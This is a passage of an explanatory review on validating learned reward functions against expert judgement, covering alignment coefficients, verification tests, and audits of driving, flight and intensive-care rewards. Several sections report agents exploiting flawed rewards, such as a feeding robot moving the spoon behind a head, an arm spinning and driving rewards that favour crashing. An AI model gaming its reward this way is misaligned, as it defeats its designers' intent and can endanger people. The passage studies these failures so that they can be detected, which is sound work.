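Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't affect the coefficient, because it never changes which of two returns is higher. Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect it either if trajectories never end. If trajectories end at different times, an added constant can change which return is higher, as it did in the maze where a bonus for every step made it better to avoid the exit.

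Potential shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged if and only if the two options in each pair have the same start state, or the same probabilities of starting in each state. Shaping subtracts the start state's potential from the return, and this cancels only if it is the same for both options. For example, suppose deliveries from two depots have returns of 6 and 5, and the depots have potentials of 2 and 0. The shaped returns are 4 and 5, so the order reverses even though the shaping wouldn't change how a robot behaves. An expert should therefore compare attempts that start in the same state.

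The coefficient can also compare two reward functions if one of them takes the expert's place. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with a simulator's own reward. One learning method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88 on a running task but 0.35 on a task where a humanoid has to stand up. The scores cover only trajectories that occurred during training, so they don't measure how well the rewards agree on other trajectories.

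### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. The participants were repeatedly shown two reward functions and tried to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward spent more time not hungry. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the differences in ranking as well. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient, and most preferred the version with the chart.

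In place of an expert's judgement, the researchers in this study used a formula that ranked the 12 trajectories by time spent not hungry, the same measure they later used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the coefficient well when the ranking it is based on is correct, but it can't show whether a person's ranking would have worked as well.

The choices were also easy in one respect, because participants were mostly telling mediocre rewards from useless ones. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than 2 of the 200 steps not hungry, on average. The figure was between 30 and 52 for agents trained on the better reward, and about 96 for the best possible policy. A team near the end of a project has to choose between rewards that all work fairly well.

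In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues ran a harder test with Lunar Lander. Another 11 practitioners tuned all eight of the reward's weights to match the preferences of an expert, this time a person, who had watched and compared 148 pairs of video clips. The expert was one of the researchers. Five participants saw the returns that their weights gave to the clips, and the other six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad. The average was 20% without the coefficient and 63% with it. The individual results are more informative:

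| Final coefficient | Participant saw it? | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

The 20% average comes entirely from one participant, whose agents landed 99% of the time, while the other four participants' agents never landed. The reported p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same data gives about 0.08. The result is encouraging, but a few more participants could change it considerably.

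In this small sample, only low coefficients reliably predicted how a reward would perform. All three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 failed, while the eight above 0.6 had success rates from 0% to 100%. The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 had a weight of 1,000 for a safe landing and 0 for everything else. It agrees well with the expert, but it gives an untrained agent no guidance until the agent happens to land safely, which probably explains the 17% success rate.

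Two similar rewards had opposite results. Both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash and −1 for distance from the pad. Agents trained on the reward with a coefficient of 0.62 always succeeded, while those trained on the reward with a coefficient of 0.68 always failed. The main differences were that the failing reward penalised tilting ten times as heavily and subtracted 0.1 for each step with an engine on. At that rate, 100 steps with the main engine on cancel the reward for a safe landing, so the agents may have learned to save fuel instead of landing. The expert's comparisons may have included too few pairs that tested this trade-off.

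### How many comparisons, and which ones?

In the grid world, a ranking of 12 trajectories was often enough to estimate the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions with small sets of trajectories and with a set of 1,200. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.83 for 12 trajectories and 0.93 for 25. An expert who fully ranks 12 trajectories orders 66 pairs. The researchers also deliberately varied the 12 trajectories, taking four each from agents that performed badly, moderately and well.

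A more complex environment may need more data. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used the coefficient to decide which were worth training on. They later checked how well the coefficient predicted which of two trained agents would be preferred. It needed about 100 preferences to predict comfortably better than chance, but their system had collected at most 40. Even the figure of 100 may be optimistic, because the test set included the preferences used to calculate the coefficient. The preferences came from a model that can interpret video, which agreed with human players 74% of the time.

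Choosing pairs of trajectories carefully can reduce the number an expert has to judge. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) favours trajectories with a high optimistic estimate, which is the estimated return plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Suppose one trajectory has an estimated return of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an estimated return of 3 with a standard deviation of 4. Adding one standard deviation gives 6 and 7, so the method is more likely to show the expert the second trajectory. This finds cases where the reward is uncertain or too high, which matters because an agent would be drawn to behaviour whose reward is too high.

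Pairs chosen like this are good for finding faults, but they are harder than average, so they give a poor estimate of overall agreement. A team could use them to improve the reward and estimate the coefficient from a separate random sample. That sample should stay out of training, since a reward fitted to an expert's judgements will agree with them.

### Training a reward on the coefficient

The Lunar Lander participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore looked for a way to do the tuning automatically. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for the usual training methods, because a small change in the weights has no effect on it unless a pair changes order. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, changes smoothly:

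Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

G(A) and G(B) are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the expert prefers A and −1 if the expert prefers B. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, each pair's contribution approaches 1 if the returns agree with the expert's preference and −1 if they disagree, so the average approaches the coefficient. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC.

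Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley-Terry training mainly in how it treats large disagreements with the expert. Suppose the expert prefers A to B, and α is 1. If the reward puts A's return 2 points below B's, the Soft-TAC loss for the pair is 1.96 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 2.13. If the gap is 10 points, the losses are 2.00 and 10.00. Because the Soft-TAC loss barely changes once the disagreement is large, the 10-point pair has almost no effect on the weights, whereas it still has a strong effect under Bradley-Terry.

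Soft-TAC may treat a rare disagreement between the reward and the expert as noise, which is useful if the expert made a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that random mistakes don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each pair is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one, and some permitted reward fits all the right labels. The proof is for the limit where α goes to infinity, while the experiments used α = 1. Treating a disagreement as noise is a drawback if the expert is right and the reward is badly wrong, for example when only one comparison in the data involves a dangerous manoeuvre.

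In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for agents trained on Bradley-Terry rewards, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward landed on the pad 100% of the time. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the two methods performed almost equally, and both earned less than half the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

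Soft-TAC did better than Bradley-Terry in Gran Turismo. When the researchers preferred whichever car had the faster lap, Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, compared with 0.5 for Bradley-Terry. The average lap time was 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with Bradley-Terry. Because the preferences came from lap times, this experiment tested the training method and not human judgement. In another experiment, people ranked videos from most aggressive to most timid. Agents trained with Soft-TAC to be aggressive collided more and attempted more overtaking than those trained to be timid, as intended.

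### Tests that give a verdict

A coefficient alone doesn't show how much agreement is enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead design a short questionnaire that an agent either passes or fails. An agent should pass if, from every state, its policy's return under the human's reward is within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0, the policy must be optimal.

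Their strongest results assume that the agent acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the human's reward also uses. Each question then checks one inequality between the weights. Take the delivery robot's choice between the careful route, the short cut and the depot, and call its weights p for progress, e for energy and c for collisions. The careful route returns p − 4e, the short cut p − 2e − c, and the depot 0. The careful route is best if c > 2e and p > 4e, so a complete test has two questions:

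1. Is the careful route better than the short cut?
2. Is the careful route better than the depot?

The faulty learned reward, with weights of 10, 1 and 5, passes this test because 5 > 2 and 10 > 4. With the side streets closed, the test would instead check whether the depot is better than the short cut, which requires c > p − 2e. The reward fails this test because 5 is less than 8. A pass is therefore valid only for the environment the test was designed for, whereas people expect a pass in a human driving test to carry over to other roads.

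Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to check an agent for every environment with the same states and the same human reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the agent's entire optimal policy in it, which is rarely possible in practice. If the tester can only ask what the agent would do in particular states, no list of questions can guarantee exact alignment, because the agent might choose differently the next time.

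When the human can't write down a reward, the method builds the test from the human's preferences. It drops questions where the two options are nearly equal, because people answer these inconsistently and an acceptable agent might fail them. But dropping too many questions lets bad agents pass. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one had only six questions.

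When the researchers provided real preferences themselves, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of rewards designed to be about half aligned and half misaligned. To decide which rewards were truly aligned, the researchers looked at one optimal trajectory for each and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that this is unjustified, because a reward can produce one reasonable trajectory and still be wrong in situations the trajectory never reaches. The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

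### Asking why a situation is good or bad

An expert who compares only behaviour may not notice that a reward produces the right behaviour for the wrong reason. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of drivers stopping for people walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs without people. Rewards for stopping for "pedestrians with dogs" and for "pedestrians or dogs" therefore fit the recordings equally well, but the first might let the car hit a stray dog.

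In one method, an expert reviews an explanation of the learned reward in a familiar situation, such as a person crossing with two dogs. The explanation gives the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. If the dogs contributed almost nothing, the expert can fail the explanation without having to think of a stray dog in advance. The expert then compares it with an explanation from another reward that fits the data and picks the better one, and the algorithm updates its estimate. This repeats until the reward passes in every test situation.

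In a small simulation of this example, policies from the original learning method had an average return of −4.19 in new situations. Explanation feedback raised the average to −2.01, compared with a best possible return of −2.00. Adding more ranked trajectories eventually stopped helping because new recordings from the same source never included the missing cases.

The result depended on the type of explanation. The successful version showed whether each feature raised or lowered the reward. A saliency map showed only how much each feature mattered, and using it reduced the average return to −15.6, far worse than with no feedback. The expert could see from the map that dogs mattered, but not whether the reward was for stopping or for driving on.

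Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, so it is unknown whether experts can judge these explanations reliably. Their strongest theoretical result is that one perfect explanation can reveal the whole reward if the reward is a weighted sum of features. But that explanation is the list of weights, and an expert who could supply it wouldn't need a learned reward. Choosing the better of two explanations is more realistic. In theory, about seven choices between random explanations would rule out 99% of the possible rewards, but in the experiments accuracy kept improving up to 64 choices.

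### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the expert's answers as the standard, but experts often disagree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life.

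How good a coefficient is depends on how often the experts agree with each other. These experts agreed 71.4% of the time, so scoring one's preferences against another's would give a coefficient of only about 0.43. The players in the Gran Turismo study agreed 78.5% of the time, which corresponds to 0.57. A reward with a coefficient of 0.6 might be as good as the data can show in one task and clearly faulty in another where experts almost always agree.

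A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, though researchers often treat agreement between people as the upper limit. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and each expert independently gives it 83% of the time. Two experts then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), because either can be wrong. A model that was always right would agree with each expert 83% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls the 71.4% agreement between people a practical upper bound, and its own model reaches 65.7%. That model may therefore be much further from the true limit than these two figures suggest.

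*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses an automatic scorer to detect persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, and 247 crowd workers checked the scorer's results. When two workers rated the same transcript, they agreed with each other less often than either agreed with the scorer.

Raw agreement can also look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

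κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the crowd workers answered yes-or-no questions about each transcript, they agreed 68% of the time, but κ was only 0.27 because chance alone would produce about 56% agreement. When they judged whether the scorer's findings were correct, they agreed 76% of the time, but κ fell to 0.14. Most workers accepted most findings, so chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, and the observed 76% provides little evidence.

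Agreement between people is still a useful comparison when a score matches their judgements much less often than they agree with each other. *RideWay* (2026) tests how efficiently AI agents complete tasks with software tools, and compares its efficiency formula with two people's judgements. The two people agreed on 18 of 23 pairs, while the formula matched one person's judgements on 12 and the other's on 14. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the formula captures what the two people meant by efficiency.

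Adding more experts reduces random errors, but it doesn't resolve real differences in what they want. Suppose three experts rank three driving styles in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward can match at most two of these three preferences, so the best possible coefficient is 0.33. Each expert's own ranking is consistent, so a separate coefficient for each expert would show that they disagree about the goal, which can't be seen from the pooled score.

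### When experts make the same mistake

Adding experts makes the majority judgement less accurate if they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a wrong but confident and well-written answer persuades each expert 60% of the time. A majority of three independent experts will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will choose it 85% of the time. Soft-TAC's protection against noise also fails here, because it requires each pair's label to be more likely right than wrong. High agreement between the experts would make the wrong labels look reliable.

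Training the experts may not solve the problem. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), people tried to predict from a language model's reasoning whether its final answer would be aligned. The half who first studied examples with the correct answers were less accurate and agreed less with one another than the other half. One person spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a consistent strategy. The difference may be due to chance, but the study gives no reason to expect a short training session to be enough.

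Giving experts evidence that doesn't come from the output they are judging may help more. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using agents, six annotators first tried out the software environments to learn what the applications could do. Three annotators then judged each recording independently and wrote down their reasons. More experienced reviewers settled disagreements, and the team rechecked a set of hard cases. The whole process took about 800 hours. Reviewing only disagreements would miss mistakes that all three annotators shared, so it would also help to include some cases where the right answer is known from another source, such as a recording in which the agent said it had saved a file but hadn't.

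## What have reward checks found in driving, aviation and medicine?

Most of the experiments so far used games or simulated robots, often with a known true reward. In driving, aviation and medicine, nobody has written down the true reward, and acting on a wrong learned reward could injure people. Researchers in these fields have checked some learned rewards against what people want, and others only against the kind of data they were learned from.

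### Eight checks for driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for any reward function. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them in detail.

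| Check | Question | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward steer behaviour, instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Does the reward agree with people when one trip is clearly better? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
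| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before staying parked is better? | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes | Do trained agents misbehave in a way that the reward encourages? | No catastrophic case, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something people care about? | Not counted |
| Redundant outcomes | Does the reward count one outcome twice? | Not counted |
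| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | Yes, for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the task, such as the discount factor? | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms include penalties for changing lanes and bonuses for overtaking. A lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Saving fuel can also conflict with avoiding a collision, but fuel is a real cost, so a correct weight produces the right trade-off. Changing lanes does no harm in itself, so a penalty for it has no correct weight. Potential shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

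Knox and colleagues suggest testing a suspected loophole by editing a recorded trip just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the edited trip has a lower return, the reward function probably encourages that behaviour. For example, a reward function would fail this test if a car could collect the same progress reward repeatedly by driving in circles.

The warnings need more interpretation. Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count damage to the car, but each also covers something the other doesn't, such as injuries or wear. Designing a reward by trial and error is risky because the designers fit it to one algorithm and one length of training, then use it elsewhere. Knox and colleagues accept changing the reward, however, when watching an agent has taught the designers something about what they want.

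### The crash rate built into a reward

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a crash at 60 km/h therefore has a return of about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while staying parked has a return of 0. Finishing the trip has a return of 1,003, but a car that can't finish safely would get a higher return by driving and crashing than by staying parked.

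Seven of the nine rewards had this fault, although one of the seven came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The other two rewards ranked the outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues tested them with a gamble. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

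One of the two rewards is for crossing a junction. Its return is 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out, and −10.1 for a crash halfway. Attempting the crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83, which is about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that drives more than 0.11 km per crash scores better than a parked one. For the other reward, which is for driving among pedestrians, the threshold is 1.02 km per crash. A car that crashes every 1.02 km still crashes at about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

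These figures rest on rough assumptions about speeds and distances, and the human figures include only collisions reported to the police, but neither problem is likely to explain a 2,000-fold gap. The junction reward's collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to require even the drunk teenager's safety record of roughly one crash per 2,000 km.

Designers have a reason to avoid a heavy collision penalty, because a car that is still learning crashes often and the penalty teaches it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did with the falling penalty in Bipedal Walker. The low penalty is then a temporary training aid, and the final reward still reflects how bad a crash is.

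A reward that passes these comparisons can still fail others. If a taxi's reward includes the share of the route it covers, a taxi that always stops halfway earns as much for progress, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before starting. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so designers could set the weights without relying on trial and error. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020.

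Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed driving rewards from some of the same papers and many others. They found similar faults, including nine papers whose rewards left out passenger comfort. They object that the eight checks are impractical to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and call for automatic validation, perhaps starting with programs that generate dangerous scenarios. This objection is strongest for loopholes, since nobody can list every way a car might misbehave. But comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and it revealed faults in most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested.

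### A reward inferred from flight data

The driving rewards were mostly hand-written, but the same questions apply to learned ones. Airlines usually monitor flights by checking whether any measurement crosses a fixed limit. In *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026) tried to detect smaller departures from good practice. They used recordings of 3,325 approaches on the route from Lhasa to Chengdu, all of which ended safely and stayed within the limits.

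The researchers assigned each second of flight to one of 27 states, according to how fast the aircraft was descending, whether it was turning, and whether its speed was changing. The flights spent 90% of their time in the nominal state, in which the aircraft descends steadily and holds its heading and speed. As expert demonstrations, the researchers used the 20% of training flights that spent the largest share of their time in the nominal state. IRL then produced a reward of 5.52 for that state and less than 2 for every other.

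To test the reward, Chen and colleagues altered recordings of normal flights to make 510 deviant ones, for example by adding a rolling motion. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deviant flight gets a worse score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores based on the learned reward had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.685 for a hand-written reward.

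Most of that gap reflects how poor the hand-written reward was. The share of time in the nominal state, which is equivalent to a hand-written reward of 1 for each second in that state and 0 otherwise, reached 0.926 without any learning. A measure of how varied a flight's states were reached 0.936, and IRL improved on that by only 0.005. The test also favoured all these scores, because the researchers kept an altered flight only if the alteration cut the time in the nominal state by more than 5%, which excluded deviations that the 27 states couldn't register.

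The reward was stable when the researchers redefined "expert". They chose a new set of expert flights by how smoothly the raw measurements varied, and only 6.2% of flights qualified under both definitions. The two rewards still ranked the 27 states almost identically, with a Kendall correlation of 0.91 (the same scale as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient).

Chen and colleagues explain that IRL matches the average behaviour of the expert group, and that the two expert groups had nearly the same averages. But the flights that didn't qualify as expert were similar too, spending 92.6% of their time in the nominal state, compared with 95.4% for the original experts. Restarting the training from different random values changed the ranking about as much as redefining the experts did, with an average correlation of 0.89. The reward may therefore describe what nearly all these flights have in common.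 Learning a reward from the worst fifth of flights would test this. A similar ranking would mean that the ranking's stability has little to do with expertise.

Neither stability nor prediction shows that the reward matches what pilots value. The second-highest reward, 1.91, is for a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute with steady heading and speed. A steady descent with a slight turn has a reward of only 1.25. Chen and colleagues note that such fast descents are considered unstable under guidance on stable approaches. They probably have a high reward because they are more common in the recordings than turns, and IRL infers what experts want from what they do often. Pilots might descend fast on this mountain route because it is hard to avoid, and still consider it worse than a slight turn.

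An instructor could help settle this by comparing pairs of approaches, but the study reports no pilot's judgement of the reward. A senior instructor did confirm that the artificial deviations resembled the early signs of real unstable approaches, which supports the realism of the test flights but doesn't validate the values in the reward. The study's false alarm rate of 4.2% doesn't validate them either, because the alarms are based on a separate score for how unusual a flight's changes of state are.

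### Rewards from intensive-care records

Hospital records contain many decisions by trained people, but matching those decisions is a weak test of a reward. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. Their reward has seven terms, based on one hospital's guidelines, and IRL inferred the weights from 566 admissions. They then compared policies with doctors' decisions in another 141 admissions:

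| Weights | Same action as the doctors |
|---|---|
| Learned by IRL | 53.9% |
| All equal | 53.5% |
| Three random sets | 14.1% to 23.5% |

The test can reject some bad weights, but it barely distinguishes the learned weights, which range from 0.02 to 0.28, from equal ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and the time spent on the ventilator, but the test is weak evidence for this because a reward without those priorities fits almost as well.

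Match rates can also be high for trivial reasons. The learned policy agreed with the doctors about ventilation 99.7% of the time, but the data contain a decision every ten minutes, so a rule of always leaving the ventilator as it is would probably do nearly as well. On sedation, the policy agreed with doctors less often for patients who came off the ventilator successfully the first time (44.5%) than for those who needed it more than once (63.4%). Yu and colleagues regard only the first group's treatment as expert.

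Doctors also make mistakes, and IRL may learn from these as if they were intended. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to remove these mistakes from the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They learned a reward from all the records. For each treatment decision, they calculated how much less reward the chosen treatment was expected to bring than the best one, and averaged this over the patient's stay. They discarded the half of the records with the largest average shortfalls and learned a new reward from the rest. This assumes that a doctor who makes a few visibly unusual decisions has probably made other mistakes too.

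The method identifies atypical treatment, which isn't always bad treatment. If most doctors share a mistake, the first reward will reflect it, and the method will discard the records of doctors who avoided it. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the first reward can make the method remove the wrong records. Discarded records tended to end in states with lower reward, but the reward comes from the same data. They found no significant link for either disease between a record being discarded and the patient dying in hospital, a measure the reward hadn't used. As they point out, death is a crude measure of care, so this doesn't prove that the discarded treatment was good, but it means there is no independent support for the claim that it was worse.

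A clinician reading the reward would probably also have asked about oxygen. In the 25 sepsis states with the highest reward after pruning, patients were breathing 100% oxygen on average, with no variation. Room air is 21% oxygen, and doctors normally give pure oxygen to very ill patients. The lowest-reward states averaged 94%, so the figure may be an artefact of how the researchers processed the data.

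Errors like this matter because people may use a learned reward to judge care. Among patients with low blood pressure, Bovenzi and colleagues found that Black patients would gain more reward than White patients from the treatment most doctors favour, and they take this as a sign of unequal care. The difference in learned reward was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but whether it reflects a difference in care depends on whether the learned reward is right.

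### Learning from what doctors write

Discharge summaries contain evidence about what doctors value that isn't in their treatment decisions. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the summaries of sepsis patients and score each stay from 1, for a rapid and possibly preventable death, to 5, for a good recovery. The final dataset covers 25,370 stays. The researchers turned the scores into preferences between pairs of stays and fitted a reward to them with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Pairs got more weight if their scores were further apart and their summaries said more about sepsis treatment.

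Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. They agreed with the language model almost as closely as with each other, with weighted kappas of 0.910 and 0.917 respectively. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements most. Some of the agreement probably comes from reading whether the patient lived, because scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died and 3 to 5 are for survivors.

The clinicians checked only the labels, and a reward learned from good labels can still be bad. On new patients, the correlation between the learned reward and the language model's scores was 0.63, so the reward captures only part of what the scores contain. Each score also describes a whole stay, whereas the reward has to rate treatment every four hours. Patients who need more drugs to raise their blood pressure tend to be sicker and do worse, so the reward could learn to penalise the drugs. Hindsight can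 also bias the summaries, because the doctors who write them already know how the patient did.

Tan and colleagues also compared the reward with patient outcomes. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival, and shuffling the scores before training removed the relationship. The pattern also held for 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, which suggests the reward wasn't just fitting one hospital's records. But the summaries describe how patients recovered, so these outcomes had already influenced the scores. Patients also tended to do better when their treatment was closer to the learned policy's recommendations. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but they say this association doesn't show that following the policy would help.

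### Approving a recommendation or approving a reward

An expert can approve a recommendation without endorsing the reward behind it. Someone who watches the delivery robot take the careful route would approve of the route with a collision weight of either 5 or 20. A doctor could agree with a sedative dose without knowing whether the reward scores it highly for keeping the heart rate steady or for shortening the time on the ventilator. Those two reasons could lead to different doses for the next patient. Reviewing recommendations helps check safety in the cases reviewed, but to judge the reward, experts need to inspect its weights or compare its rankings with their own.

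The studies differ in what people judged and what else the researchers used as a test:

| Study | What people judged | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | The reward's ranking of trips | Human crash rates |
| Chen and colleagues | The artificial deviations | Detection of those deviations, and stability |
| Yu and colleagues | Neither the recommendations nor the reward | Matches with recorded decisions |
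| Bovenzi and colleagues | Neither the recommendations nor the reward | Deaths in hospital |
| Tan and colleagues | A sample of the labels | Patient outcomes, including at another hospital |

Only Knox and colleagues compared the reward itself with a judgement that wasn't used to produce it. They judged that anyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash, which few people would dispute. Yu and colleagues tested only how well their reward reproduced more decisions of the kind it was fitted to. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on flights selected using the same states that defined the experts. The hospital deaths and the Amsterdam records went beyond the original training data, but they can't show whether doctors would accept the trade-offs in either reward.

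## Which features does a learned reward respond to?

An expert can agree with a reward's rankings without knowing which features produced them. A feature is any property of the thing being scored, such as a robot's speed or the length of a response. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, a reward that depends on the wrong one can fit as well as one that depends on the right one, a problem researchers call causal confusion.

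### How the wrong feature enters a reward

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a set of small tasks to study the problem. In some, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is as good a sign of success as being at the goal.

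A simplified version shows how such recordings can mislead a learning algorithm. Suppose the reward for each step is w₁ if the agent is at the goal, plus w₂ if the water is still. In the recordings, the water is still exactly when the agent is at the goal, so a trajectory with n steps at the goal has a return of n(w₁ + w₂). Preferences between trajectories therefore depend only on the sum of the weights. If the sum is 2, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit equally well.

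Training often adds a penalty on the squared weights to keep them small. Here the penalties are 4, 2 and 4, so training would settle on (1, 1), which gives still water half the credit. In a 15-step episode with the goal 10 steps away, an agent that walks to the goal and stays there earns 5 × 2 = 10, while an agent that never moves earns 15 × 1 = 15. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, and a test on unused recordings wouldn't reveal it.

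### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, provided the first systematic evidence of this problem in preference learning. They used three simulated robot tasks with known rewards. For each task, they generated trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert policy, labelled 52,326 pairs according to the true reward, and fitted a reward to the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

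| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher return to the worse policy. In the reaching task, it gave 45.0 to the policy that usually failed and 3.4 to the one that usually succeeded. The poor performance was therefore due to the reward, not to a failure in training.

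The feeding robot was supposed to reduce the distance between the spoon and the person's mouth. In nearly all the trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the distance and the signed difference between the two positions fall together. The learned reward depended on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot could get a higher reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

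In the reaching task, the reward network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. High speeds were slightly more common in high-reward states, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed these inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its learned reward responded wrongly to the spoon's position, which the true reward depends on.

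Tien and colleagues simulated judges who sometimes chose wrongly, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and judges who skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. Rewards learned from either kind of judge were at least as accurate on new pairs as rewards learned from a perfect judge, but produced far worse policies. On the training transitions, these rewards were closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than rewards learned from a perfect judge, but they were further from it on the transitions that the trained policies visited.

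Hiding a relevant feature had the largest effect. When the feeding reward didn't include the food particles, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward without the same information succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the policy didn't need the food particles as an input as long as the reward included them.

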